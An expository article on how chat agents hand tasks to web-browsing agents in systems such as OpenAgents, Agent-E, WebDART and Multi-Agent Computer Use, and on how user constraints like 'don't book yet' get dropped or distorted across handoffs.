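# How a chat agent splits a user's request for a web-browsing agent, and whether the instructions still match what the user wants

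## The user, the chat agent and the browsing agent

Many AI assistants that use the web on a person's behalf divide the work between two agents. A chat agent talks with the user and decides what to pass on to a browsing agent, which opens pages, clicks and types in a web browser. When a request requires the web, the chat agent writes instructions and the browsing agent carries them out, often without seeing the rest of the conversation. In OpenAgents (2023), an early example, the chat agent passes web tasks to a browser. Commercial products now use the same arrangement.

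The browsing agent therefore acts on instructions that a language model wrote, rather than on the user's own words. These instructions may not match the user's intent, which includes unstated preferences and things the user does not want done. A mismatch is more serious here than in ordinary chat, because a user can ignore a bad answer, but undoing a hotel reservation for the wrong dates takes phone calls and sometimes money.

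### How an agent works

A large language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a search engine or a browser, and running it repeatedly. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle as thought, action, observation, and then thought again. The model writes out what the situation calls for and picks a tool, and the surrounding program adds the tool's result to the text the model reads next. If a search page comes back empty, the model can change its approach in the next thought without anyone stepping in.

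Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, write one turn of this loop, for an agent on the web, as a formula:

*aₜ = f(T, sₜ, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})*

*T* is the task instruction, *sₜ* is what the agent can observe of the website at step *t*, and the *a*'s in the braces are the actions the agent has already taken. The model *f* returns the next action, the website changes, and this repeats until the task is complete. The model uses *T* at every step, so a mistake in *T* can affect every action. In the survey, *T* is the user's own instruction, but in a divided assistant, the chat agent writes the browsing agent's *T*.

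The contents of *sₜ* depend on the agent's design. An agent can read a web page as HTML, the code behind it, or as an image. It can also read the accessibility tree, a shorter outline that browsers provide for screen readers, with the role and label of each button, link and text box. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by which of these they mainly read. Browser Use, an open-source agent, parses HTML, and Microsoft's WebSurfer relies on the accessibility tree. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents built on Claude and Gemini work from screenshots. An agent that reads screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button below the visible part of the page. One that reads the page's structure may already have that button in its input, along with material that human visitors never see.

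The text versions differ greatly in length. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 330 workplace tasks and counted about 6,700 input tokens (the short pieces into which models break text) per step with the accessibility tree and about 57,000 with HTML. Strong models did better with HTML. GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting, for example, completed 73.3% of the tasks with HTML and 55.8% with the tree. The small open model gpt-oss-20b did worse with HTML, completing 27.6% of the tasks compared with 46.4% with the tree, partly because it began referring to page elements that did not exist.

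Another weakness of the tree is that it depends on developers to label elements. In the newer collection of app screens that *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Those were apps, not web pages, so the figure may not carry over. Even so, missing labels are one reason for the recent move towards screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of computer-using agents, notes this move and follows it.

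The browsing agent chooses from a small set of simple actions. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of working test websites, each element of a page has a number. To click "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent issues "click [1582]". The list of actions in *WEBSERV* (2025) is much the same: click, hover, type, choose from a menu, go to an address, switch tabs, and end the task with an answer. Agents that work from pixels use coordinates instead of element numbers. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) has 11 actions for agents with access to the page's structure and 18 lower-level mouse and keyboard operations for those without.

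None of these lists contains an action called "book a hotel". The agent uses the same click action to open a photograph and to confirm a reservation, only on different elements of the page. If a designer removed clicking to prevent bookings, the agent could no longer read the reviews.

### Why designers separate the two roles

A chat agent that delegates to a browsing agent is an orchestrator, which is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts. Other names for this role in papers are planner, manager, supervisor and lead. The browsing agent is the executor, which is an agent that carries out a part of the task and is also called a subagent or worker.

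One reason to have both a chat agent and a browsing agent is that web pages are long. A model's context is the text it works from when it produces its next output, and ten HTML pages of the size Enomoto and colleagues measured would add more than half a million tokens to it. According to Zhu and colleagues, output gets worse well before the context is full, because the relevant text makes up a shrinking share of it. Systems that make room by cutting the oldest text can also drop a constraint the user stated at the start, even though it still applies. If a separate browsing agent reads the pages, they accumulate in its context and the chat agent's stays short. Google's *Subagents*, a page of documentation for its Gemini command-line assistant, gives this reason. A reply to Damien_Menigaux in *Antigravity sub agents*, a thread on Google's developer forum, adds that having a browser subagent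 do the web research lets the main model concentrate on high-level reasoning.

Separate agents can also have their own prompts and tools, and several can work at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with parallel subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research questions. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test covered searching for information, not filling in forms. The company attributes much of the advantage of such systems to the amount of text they process. They used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents.

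Because the two agents are separate, the executor has only what the orchestrator sends. The sub-instruction is the text that tells the executor what to do, and the handoff is the passing of that text, with any accompanying context. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The prompt is the only content the parent passes to it, so the prompt has to include any decision the subagent needs. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. The parent receives only the subagent's final message.

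Cursor, a code editor with agents, works in a similar way. In *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a complaint to Cursor's makers, Nikolay_Kolev called the workflow highly unreliable for complex tasks because he could not pass a message to a subagent unaltered. The reply was that the model was following its instructions. The subagent cannot access the user's message, so Cursor's prompt tells the parent agent to write a detailed description of the task. The more detailed the description is, the more of it comes from the model.

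### One request, four chances to change it

Suppose a user types: "Find me a quiet hotel near the conference for under $200 a night, but don't book yet."

The goal is a suggestion for a hotel near the conference. The price is an explicit limit and fairly easy to check, although the user has not said whether it includes taxes. "Quiet" is a vague preference that might mean a side street, a room at the back, or no bar downstairs. The user did not specify the conference or the nights in this sentence, but half an hour earlier in the conversation had mentioned a dentistry congress in Lisbon and flights that land on 9 March and leave on the 12th. Booking is a reserved action, which the agents may not take until the user approves it. MasDrift (2026) measures whether limits of this sort are preserved in the handoff.

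The meaning can first change when the chat agent interprets the request. It might take "quiet" to mean a quiet part of town and favour the suburbs, when the user sleeps badly and wants a room away from the street. The request alone doesn't show which meaning is right, so the chat agent can ask, look for clues earlier in the conversation, or guess.

The chat agent may then split the task, for example by assigning one browsing agent to list hotels under $200 and another to check walking distances. Both subtasks are sensible, but neither covers noise. Anthropic had the same problem in its research system, where short instructions led subagents to duplicate work and leave gaps. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output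 format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Ning and colleagues distinguish agents that break an instruction into sub-tasks from agents that handle it whole, which cannot leave gaps by splitting the task.

The chat agent then writes the sub-instruction. Even if it understood "don't book yet", it may write "the user will probably want to confirm before booking", which turns a prohibition into a remark about the user's likely wishes. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs in agent workflows outside the browser, and this is one of the changes it examines. A summary for the next agent can drop a restriction altogether or turn a stop into a caveat.

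The last point where an error can enter is the browsing agent's report to the chat agent. Suppose the browsing agent opens the page of a $185 hotel, which mentions building work until April, but reports only the hotel's name, price and distance. The chat agent, which never saw the page, then recommends the hotel as quiet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found losses of this kind in every model it tested, in artificial worlds where the experimenters knew the right answer. Agents left observations out of their notes when they had not yet worked out why those observations mattered, and the next agent could not recover them. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the two strongest models wrote notes of the same length from the full record instead, they recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest.

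All of these errors can happen without an attacker. Text planted on web pages can hijack an agent, a serious problem with its own literature, but in most cases where the instructions don't match what the user wants, the user, the agents and the websites are all behaving normally. The result is drift, a difference between what the user asked for and what the agents are doing that develops over handoffs or turns.

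### Three kinds of error

If the user in the hotel example comes back to find a room booked, the booking could have come about in at least three ways.

- The chat agent misread the request. It took "don't book yet" to mean "don't pay yet", and told the browsing agent to make a reservation with free cancellation.
- The chat agent read the request correctly and passed it on badly. The sub-instruction described the hotel and left out the ban on booking.
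- The sub-instruction was right and the browsing agent executed it badly. It clicked "Reserve" expecting to see the full price, and the site confirmed the room.

The user sees the same confirmation email in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. If the chat agent might misread the request, it can ask a question before it delegates. If the answer was already in the conversation but never reached the browsing agent, a question doesn't help, but sending the user's own words along with the rewritten task does. If the browsing agent makes a mistake despite a perfect handoff, the remedy is a more capable browsing agent or a check that interrupts the click. Improving the wrong component can do harm, since a more capable browsing agent will complete a mistaken instruction more reliably.

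Telling the three apart requires comparing the information the orchestrator had, the instructions it wrote, and what the executor did. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for software building in *AppSci-Bench*, where an orchestrator interviews a simulated business customer and then delegates the programming to a subagent that sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. They sorted failures into elicitation gaps (the orchestrator never obtained a detail), hand-off losses (it had the detail but left it out of the instructions) and implementation errors (the subagent received the detail but still got it wrong). This is the same three-way division, except that an elicitation gap is a little narrower than a misread intent.

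In one of their cases, a program failed because the orchestrator left one field name out of its instruction. The program had to review contracts that arrived in a field named "file_data". The orchestrator had that name in its own prompt but told the subagent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent therefore wrote code that looked under three other names, and the finished program never read a contract.

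Hand-off losses occurred in 29 of 292 builds, and all 29 involved the field for attached files. Of the 25 failures in fields that the customer required in the program's replies, 19 were elicitation gaps and six were implementation errors. On the contract-review task, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the attachment field in 18 builds each, while GPT-5.5 lost it in four builds and GPT-OSS-120B in eight.

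Strong models may still lose context in ways that are hard to measure. Srivastava and colleagues chose field names because a name either appears in the text or does not, and they describe most other context loss as hard to measure. In the hotel request, only the $200 is as easy to check as a field name. Searching the sub-instruction for "quiet" would show whether the word had been passed on, but not whether the browsing agent was looking for a room at the back of the hotel or a hotel in the suburbs.

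## OpenAgents (2023): a chat agent that passes web tasks to a browser

*OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source platform with three assistants: one for data analysis, one for calling more than 200 outside services, and a Web Agent for operating websites. The Web Agent, which combines a chat agent with a browsing agent, is now outdated. XLang, the research group that built it, recommended running it on GPT-4, and its browser extension was last updated on 9 August 2023, according to the store listing. The paper is still useful because it includes the prompts, so a reader can follow a request from the conversation to the browser.

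The *Design* page of XLang's project documentation compares the chat agent to an ordinary chatbot with one very powerful plugin, the browsing agent. In its example, a user wants to know what people think of a film before watching it. The chat agent turns the question into a query, "Search comments about movie M", and picks a starting address. A window opens on the film site IMDb, where the browsing agent types, clicks and stops on the page of comments. The chat agent receives that page and a history of the browsing agent's actions, and uses them to answer the user.

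Xie and colleagues give several reasons for this arrangement. The chat agent processes the user's question and any starting address before passing them on, which they believe ensures "a strong alignment with user intentions". The chat agent also splits requests that are complex or seem ambiguous into sub-tasks and sends them to the browsing agent one after another. The user can chat between browsing tasks, and developers can improve either agent separately.

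Splitting a request helps with complexity but is poorly suited to resolving ambiguity. Dividing the hotel request into three smaller tasks leaves "quiet" as unclear as before.

### How the chat agent writes the instruction

In the chat agent's prompt, the browsing agent is a plugin called WeBot, which can help with "booking a hotel, buying a ticket, or searching for information". The prompt also includes today's date, so the chat agent can work out which day "next Friday" is. The procedure that Xie and colleagues set for the chat agent is roughly this:

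1. Try to break the question into several parts and answer them one by one.
2. In each response, either reply to the user directly or make exactly one call to WeBot.
3. To make a call, write a natural-language query by "using/paraphrasing human query". Never write code.
4. When WeBot returns, check whether there was an interruption. If so, never try again on your own initiative.
5. If WeBot failed for any other reason, tell the user what the error was.
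6. Otherwise, judge whether the result answers the user's initial question, and then either give a full answer or call WeBot again.

In the third step, the chat agent hands off the task through a call with two fields, the tool's name, which is always WeBot, and the query, which is a single string of text. The call has no separate field for the user's limits or for reserved actions, so these reach WeBot only if the chat agent writes them into the query. It also has no field for the starting address, although according to the documentation the chat agent chooses that address.

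"Using/paraphrasing" lets the chat agent either copy the user's sentence or rewrite it, and the prompt doesn't specify what a rewrite must keep. *Lost in Delegation*, from 2026, measures how this kind of rewriting affects a question. The prompt also has no instruction to ask the user when a request is unclear. The chat agent could ask, since it may always reply directly, but Xie and colleagues urge it to try its best to use WeBot and add that it need not mention doing so. It may explain itself before a call, but it doesn't have to show the user the string it sends to WeBot.

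Making one call at a time lets the chat agent use the result of one call in the next. If the first call finds the address of the conference venue, the chat agent can include that address in its instructions for the hotel search. If it had written all its instructions at the start, the hotel search would have had to begin without the address.

The sixth step is less clear in the paper than in the list above. The printed instructions require the chat agent to choose between numbers 2 and 3, but number 2 is missing. Number 1 is to evaluate WeBot's response, and number 3 is to deliver the answer. In the otherwise similar prompt for the Plugins Agent, the platform's assistant for outside services, number 2 allows up to five more calls. The data assistant's version allows three. Number 2 was probably left out of WeBot's version by mistake, since the format for another call is still included, but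 as printed that version sets no limit on repeat calls.

### What the browsing agent has to work with

WeBot is a second language model with its own prompt. At each step it receives the task, the actions it has already taken, the current time, and a processed version of the page's HTML. It replies with a short thought and one action, such as clicking an element by its number.

WeBot receives the task after the words "The user requests the following task", but the task is a string from the chat agent and may be a paraphrase. WeBot doesn't have the conversation, so it can't compare the string with what the user said. If the string is "find hotels under $200", WeBot has no way to know about anything else the user asked for.

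Most of WeBot's rules are about how to operate websites. It must check whether its last action worked, and retry a failed action once before trying another way. If a list of suggestions appears when it types into a search box, it must click one before moving on. It must not assume that an element keeps the same number from one step to the next. None of the rules covers payments, reservations or messages, or tells WeBot to pause before an action that is hard to undo. The sample response in the prompt, which shows WeBot the format, is a decision to click "add to cart".

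One rule requires WeBot to rewrite the instruction again, as a suitable search query, before typing it. On the property site Zillow, for example, it should enter "New York" when the request is for New York apartments. This is sensible because the search box takes a place, but any requirement the box cannot accept has to be met later, through a filter or by reading the listings.

Xie and colleagues also insert a plan into WeBot's prompt. WeBot must follow the rules but need not follow the plan exactly. The paper does not explain how the system makes the plan, and it refers readers to the project's code for details of the prompts' variables. If a model writes the plan from the string alone, anything missing from the string will also be missing from the plan. A model with access to the whole conversation could restore "do not book", but the ban would then be part of a plan that WeBot need not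 follow exactly.

WeBot finishes when the current page has enough information for the user to solve the problem. According to its prompt, the last page it visited then goes to another model, which is responsible for chatting with the user. This conflicts with the main text of the paper, where the web agent "delivers the final response to the user". In both the prompts and the project's documentation, the chat agent evaluates the page and writes the answer. The contradiction may come from loose naming, since a diagram in the conference version of *OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) labels the two parts "Web Agent (chat)" and "Web Agent (browse)". If "web agent" means both parts, the sentence in the main text is true.

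Returning the page has an advantage over returning a summary. If WeBot stops on the page of the hotel with building work, the chat agent may see the notice itself. But the chat agent receives only the last page. If WeBot looks at three hotels and stops on the third, the action history shows that it opened the first two pages but not what they contained.

### The hotel request in these prompts

In the hotel example, the city, the congress and the dates come from earlier in the conversation, and the rest comes from the request. The table has three invented strings that the chat agent might write. The prompt permits all of them because each is in natural language, contains no code, and uses or paraphrases the request.

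| String sent to WeBot | What WeBot does not learn |
|---|---|
| Find a quiet hotel near the conference for under $200 a night, but don't book yet. | Which conference, which city and which nights |
| Find hotels under $200 a night near the dentistry congress in Lisbon, 9 to 12 March. | That the hotel should be quiet, and that WeBot must not book it |
| Find quiet hotels under $200 a night near the dentistry congress in Lisbon, 9 to 12 March. Do not reserve or book anything. | What the user means by "quiet" |

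The first string is nearly the user's own sentence. It keeps the ban on booking but depends on a conversation that WeBot doesn't have. WeBot might not know which conference "the conference" means and return nothing useful, which the chat agent would notice. The second string supplies the missing facts, so it is more useful for a search. It is also more dangerous, because it omits the ban and nothing in it suggests that anything is missing.

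With the second string, WeBot would probably still not book a room. Its task is to find hotels, and it should stop once the page has enough information. A list of hotels with prices might be enough. But if the site shows the full price only after a click on "Reserve", WeBot might click it, because its prompt does not distinguish that click from any other. With the third string, WeBot would see the ban at every step, because the program repeats the task each time.

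Splitting the request makes this harder. Suppose the chat agent sends one string to find the venue, another to list hotels, and a third to check the total price of the best hotel. The ban applies to all three strings, so the chat agent has to repeat it in each one. The ban matters most in the third string, which is least like the user's original sentence.

The chat agent can correct some of these omissions when it evaluates the results. It still has the original request, so it may notice that the results contain nothing about noise and make another call to look through guest reviews. This takes a few more minutes, but it works for a forgotten preference. A forgotten ban can't be reliably fixed this way, because WeBot may already have made the booking by the time the chat agent evaluates the result.

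### Other assistants on the platform received more context

The Plugins Agent calls outside services such as shopping and weather tools. Its prompt is similar to the chat agent's, but Xie and colleagues tell the agent three times that it "MUST pass as much information as possible" from the conversation history when it writes the string for a plugin. WeBot's prompt has no such requirement.

In the Plugins Agent, a second model reads the string alongside the outside service's specification, fills in the fields that the service accepts, and ignores any extra material. The Plugins Agent can therefore send more detail than the service needs. In the Web Agent, the chat agent selects the details before WeBot has opened the page. The chat agent has to guess whether the site will ask for dates, a number of guests or a district, and WeBot does not receive any details that it leaves out.

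The data assistant is a closer match, because its prompt contains the same phrase about using or paraphrasing the user's query. But the prompt for its SQL tool, which writes database queries, has a place for the chat history that WeBot's prompt lacks, so a short string does less harm there. The platform already had two ways to give an executor the earlier conversation, and the printed prompts for web browsing use neither.

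Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a call to a hotel service fails immediately if it lacks dates, while a browsing agent can start with almost any string. Another is that 2023 models could take in much less text than current ones. Neither would be a strong reason to leave out a ban that can be stated in six words.

Sending everything creates other risks, because the receiving model may act on something the user mentioned only in passing, and a private detail from the conversation could end up in a website form. Still, the Plugins Agent's instruction would at least make the chat agent more likely to include "Lisbon", the dates and "don't book yet".

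### Why the earliest requirements disappear first

Even when instructed to pass on the whole history, the chat agent can pass on only what is still in its context. By default, the platform keeps the entire conversation there, but if the conversation exceeds the model's limit, the program removes the oldest rounds one at a time until the rest fits.

XLang writes the history as a sequence of rounds, each with the user's message *h*, the agent's actions *a*, its observations *o* and its reply *r*:

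*(h₁, a₁, o₁, r₁, h₂, a₂, o₂, r₂, …)*

Let *nᵢ* be the number of tokens in round *i*, *t* the number of rounds so far, and *L* the space available for history. The program removes the first *k* rounds, where *k* is the smallest number for which

*nₖ₊₁ + nₖ₊₂ + … + nₜ ≤ L*

This formula accounts for the length and order of the rounds, but not their importance. Suppose the limit is 6,000 tokens. In the first round (300 tokens), the user mentions the congress and the flights. The later rounds are a restaurant search (2,500 tokens, mostly the returned page), a question about trams (2,200), and the hotel request with its first results (2,000). The total is 7,000, so the program removes the first round. That leaves 6,700, which is still too long, so it also removes the restaurant search, leaving 4,200. Removing only the restaurant search would have left 4,500 tokens and kept the information about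 the congress and the flights.

People tend to state a trip's purpose, their budget and their ground rules at the start. These requirements are usually short, and they apply to everything afterwards. A rule that removes the oldest text first will therefore often delete them to make room for long web pages that nobody needs any more. Browsing in OpenAgents adds to this risk, which Section 1 described in general terms, because every returned page uses up space.

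Some of these losses are easier to catch than others. If the first round is gone and the user mentions "the conference", the chat agent can tell that something is missing and ask. But if the user said in that round, "Don't book anything without checking with me", nothing in a later request such as "get me a table for Tuesday" shows that an instruction is missing.

The rule is simple and predictable, and it sometimes helps by removing a requirement that the user has since changed. Xie and colleagues also mention extracting needed information from the history, such as actions and tool responses. Those record what the agent did, so keeping them would not by itself preserve what the user asked for.

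Cutting probably affected few conversations. Xie and colleagues reported in the 2024 version that conversations across the whole platform averaged 5.6 turns and 1,229 tokens, which suggests that most would have fitted without cuts. But the average includes the data and plugin assistants, and the token count may leave out the web pages that the browsing agent returned. The long conversations, where cutting begins, also have the most earlier requirements to lose.

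### The user can watch and stop the browser

The design's best safeguard is the user's ability to watch the browsing agent and interrupt it at any time, rather than anything in the prompts. The agent runs in the user's own copy of Chrome, through an extension that sends clicks and typing to the page and displays the plan and each step. Xie and colleagues contrast this with Browse with Bing, OpenAI's browsing feature at the time, which ran on a server where the user could hardly see the navigation or take it over.

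This lets the user check the chat agent's string as well as WeBot's actions. A user who asked for a hotel in Lisbon and sees the browser filling in the wrong dates can stop it without knowing which agent made the mistake. In the fourth step of the chat agent's procedure, Xie and colleagues have it report errors to the user but never restart after an interruption. Without this step, the chat agent might treat the interruption as an ordinary failure and start the task again, even though someone who presses "Stop" probably doesn't want the agent to continue.

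Supervising the web agent took some effort. According to XLang's *Web Agent Setup*, the user first had to install the extension and allow pop-ups. For each browsing task, the user saw a message that a new page would open in three seconds. The user then opened Chrome's developer tools, found the extension's tab and waited, and could press a red "Stop" button. At the end, the browser returned to the chat. The manual warns users not to click on the page while the agent is working, although the paper presents the ability to act on the page at any time as a strength of the design.

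The check also depends on the user noticing a problem in time to stop it, because the browsing agent does not ask for approval before making a reservation. Wrong actions are easier to notice than missing ones. For example, a booking form is hard to overlook, but a search that omits "quiet" looks like any other hotel search. Mistakes can also do more harm because the agent runs in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to shops and email. XLang warned of "unpredictable results" and declined responsibility for losses.

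### The alignment claim has no test behind it

Xie and colleagues claim that the chat agent's processing "ensures" a strong alignment with what the user wants. This is plausible up to a point. The chat agent has access to the conversation, so it can replace "the conference" with the conference's name. It can also split a long request into manageable pieces and compare each result with the original question. A browsing agent that received only the user's last sentence couldn't do any of this.

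The chat agent can also leave out the ban on booking during this same processing. Whether the processing improves the match overall depends on how often it adds something the browsing agent needs and how often it drops or distorts something, and the paper has no figures for either. Its only evidence for the Web Agent is a set of demonstrations, in which the agent finds flights, summarises film comments, plans a route on Google Maps, posts on Twitter and fills in a Google form. These show that the system can complete several kinds of task, but not how often it fails or whether it does better than a system that passes on the user's exact words.

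The 2024 version keeps the claim and adds statistics from 7,832 registered users and about 10,000 conversations. These statistics measure use and don't show whether the agent succeeded. A six-turn conversation might come from a satisfied user with more questions or from one who had to correct the agent three times. The figures combine all three assistants, and at least one is wrong, because the paper gives "over 35,000 conversations (35%)" as ending within two turns, which is more than three times the total.

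XLang called the Web Agent an "experimental research preview" and blamed some of its problems on complicated HTML, pop-up windows and advertisements. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that, in an application like theirs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the language model or from the surrounding program. A poor result on a hotel site would therefore be weak evidence that the chat agent had written a poor string.

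A direct test would compare each string with the conversation before it and record which requirements the chat agent kept, changed or lost. Srivastava and colleagues later made this kind of comparison for software development. Xie and colleagues may have had much of the material for such a test, because they designed their platform to record complete interactions and user feedback for later evaluation. Another test would run the same requests twice, once with the chat agent's paraphrase and once with the user's own words and the relevant history. Neither version of the OpenAgents paper reports either test.

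## Agent-E, WebDART and Multi-Agent Computer Use: three ways to split a web task

OpenAgents split complex requests into subtasks and sent them to the browser one after another, but its makers did not measure whether this helped. Three later systems have published success rates, and each splits web tasks in a different way. Agent-E (2024) hands the browsing agent one step at a time. WebDART (October 2025) collects web pages first and applies most of the user's limits afterwards. Multi-Agent Computer Use (June 2026) gives several browsing agents separate subtasks to work on in parallel.

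In all three systems' tests, the orchestrator starts from a single written task and has no conversation with a user. The tests therefore leave out the step in which a chat agent works out what the user wants.

### Agent-E sends one step at a time

*Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a planner and a browsing agent, both running on GPT-4 Turbo. The model is now old, but the exchange between the two agents clearly illustrates sequential splitting.

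The planner breaks the task into steps and sends them to the browsing agent one at a time. In one example, the user wants the price of a Canva Teams subscription and the minimum number of users, and one step is "Navigate to the plans and pricing section". In the conference version of the paper, Abuelsaad and colleagues specify that the browsing agent starts each step with no record of the earlier ones. When it finishes, it returns a summary of its actions, or an answer if the step was a question. The planner then decides what to do next.

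The planner never receives the web pages themselves, which can be very long (YouTube's home page is about 800,000 tokens in full). This means it can't check the browsing agent's work by looking at a page, so it is prompted to include questions and confirmations in the plan where necessary. In one run, the planner asked for a list of search results and was told there were no specific results. It concluded that its query had been too narrow and made a new plan. The planner also receives the address of the page at each step, so it can send the browsing agent back to an earlier page.

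The planner can only check the information it requests. If it requests only the price and distance of the $185 hotel in the earlier example, the response won't mention the building work.

Abuelsaad and colleagues tested Agent-E on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, with five people judging the results. Agent-E completed 73.1% of the tasks. The best earlier agent, which could use screenshots, completed 57.1%, and the best earlier text-only agent completed 52.6%. Agent-E made an average of 25 model calls per task, about a quarter of them by the planner, and took 150 seconds when it succeeded and 220 when it failed.

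It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the split, because Abuelsaad and colleagues did not test Agent-E without its planner, and the earlier agents also read pages differently and had different prompts. Many of the tasks may not have needed a planner. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent that searches Google and opens a result, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. They then ran Agent-E on Online-Mind2Web, their own set of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and told it not to use Google. Agent-E completed 28.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than SeeAct, a simpler agent from early 2024, which completed 30.7%.

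Agent-E's failures are more informative about lost requirements. On WebVoyager, it failed and reported the failure in 14.1% of tasks. In another 12.8%, it gave a wrong answer or took a wrong action without detecting the error. These undetected failures made up 68.2% of the Booking.com tasks. Abuelsaad and colleagues found that they typically happened when the agent overlooked a requirement and returned something that met only part of the request. Their figures don't separate requirements that the planner left out of a step from those that the browsing agent received and ignored.

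### WebDART collects the pages before applying the limits

*WebDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks by the type of work. Every complex task goes through navigation, information extraction and execution, in that order, but a simple one can skip a stage. The same language model does all three under different prompts, so the handoffs are between stages of one system. Yang and colleagues believe that models make mistakes when they have to browse, remember what they have found and apply the user's conditions at the same time.

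They write the initial split as

*f: (T, p) → (T_nav, T_ie, T_exec)*

where *T* is the user's task, *p* is a prompt with three worked examples, and the model *f* produces an objective for each stage. The prompt tells the model to leave constraints such as ranges and filters out of the navigation objective and apply them later. This is deliberate. Before the agent has opened the site, it can't know whether there is a filter for the constraint, and visiting every relevant page is slower but safer.

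One of their tasks is to find the three products with the most reviews in the Home Audio category, priced between $1,000 and $9,999. It goes through the stages like this:

1. **Navigation.** The first objective is to visit every product listing page under Home Audio, with no mention of price. On the category page, the agent finds a price filter. Before each action, the model checks whether the objective still makes sense, and it has the original task for comparison. It can therefore add the price range to the objective, set the filter and skip the pages of cheaper products.
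2. **Information extraction.** The model goes through the browsing history and selects the pages likely to contain the answer. It then turns each page into records with the same fields, which for this task must include the product, its price and its number of reviews.
3. **Execution.** The model writes a short Python program that removes any products outside the price range, sorts the rest by number of reviews and returns the top three. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message and corrects the code.

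The first objective leaves out the price range, but it returns later because the other stages don't rely on that objective alone. Omitting a field is more serious, because the program can't sort by number of reviews if the extraction prompt doesn't ask for it. A missed listing page is harder to notice, since the program will still rank the incomplete list correctly.

A limit on which results count can be applied later, but a ban such as "don't book yet" has to apply from the first click. WebDART's prompt mentions ranges and filters, so the model might well keep such a ban in the navigation objective, but the prompt doesn't require it to.

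Re-planning can also correct a bad split. In one task, the model had to count a user's posts in each forum. It first planned to go through every forum alphabetically, then found that the user's profile page listed all the posts and changed both the objective and the plan.

Yang and colleagues tested WebDART on WebChoreArena, a set of long chores on simulated shopping, forum, shop-administration and code-hosting sites. It completed 31.2% of the tasks with GPT-5 and 15.2% with GPT-4o, compared with 22.4% and 8.0% for the best earlier agent. The most useful comparison is with AgentOccam, which navigates in much the same way but does not separate the stages. It scored 21.6% with GPT-5 and 8.0% with GPT-4o. This suggests that the stages help, although WebDART also adds a written plan and Python code, which may account for some of the gain. WebDART also slightly beat AgentOccam on the easier WebArena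 tasks, 48.1% to 46.6%, but Yang and colleagues had switched off the split for that test.

Yang and colleagues tested re-planning separately, using GPT-4o. On shopping tasks, it raised the success rate from 18.8% to 26.5% and cut the average number of navigation steps from 32.9 to 18.2. On the other three kinds of site, the success rate rose by only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, and on the administration site the number of steps rose slightly. Navigation steps don't include the model's check before each action or the later work of extracting data, so the drop in steps overstates the savings in time and money. The paper gives no figures for either.

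### Multi-Agent Computer Use works from a graph

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) used a manager that cannot browse and up to four browsing agents that work at the same time, each on its own virtual machine. In the main tests, the manager was Claude Opus 4.6 and the browsing agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model.

The manager writes its plan as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a subtask, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the result of the first. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop, which would leave subtasks waiting for each other forever. If *deps(v)* is the set of subtasks that subtask *v* depends on and *C* is the set of completed subtasks, then *v* can start when

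*deps(v) ⊆ C*

In one example, the user is planning a trip from London to Seoul and choosing between two hotels. The manager created three subtasks: search Google Flights, read the Booking.com reviews of the Joseon Hotel, and do the same for the Lotte Hotel. None depended on another, so all three could start at once. Another task was to look up five restaurants in Hong Kong and put their details in a spreadsheet. The manager created five lookups that could run in parallel, and a sixth subtask that depended on all of them and filled in the spreadsheet.

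When a subtask finishes, the manager receives the browsing agent's response and latest screenshots. It can then add, remove or rewrite waiting subtasks, or cancel a running one. The standard settings allow 10 revisions per task. Each browsing agent sees only its own instruction, so if a waiting subtask depends on a price that another agent has just found, the manager has to write that price into the instruction.

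The last node is the combining step, where the manager uses the original task and the subtask results to write the answer for the user. Before this, it can disconnect results that have failed or that a later attempt has replaced, to keep them out of the answer. If the task ends with an action in a browser, such as filling in an online document, a browsing agent has to do it before the combining step.

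Koh and colleagues compared this system with a single Qwen agent on four sets of tasks. One set, OSWorld, consists of desktop tasks, and the other three take place on the web.

| Tasks | Success, one agent | Success, with manager | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, with manager | Manager's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 | $0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 | $0.38 |
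| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 | $0.46 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 | $0.90 |

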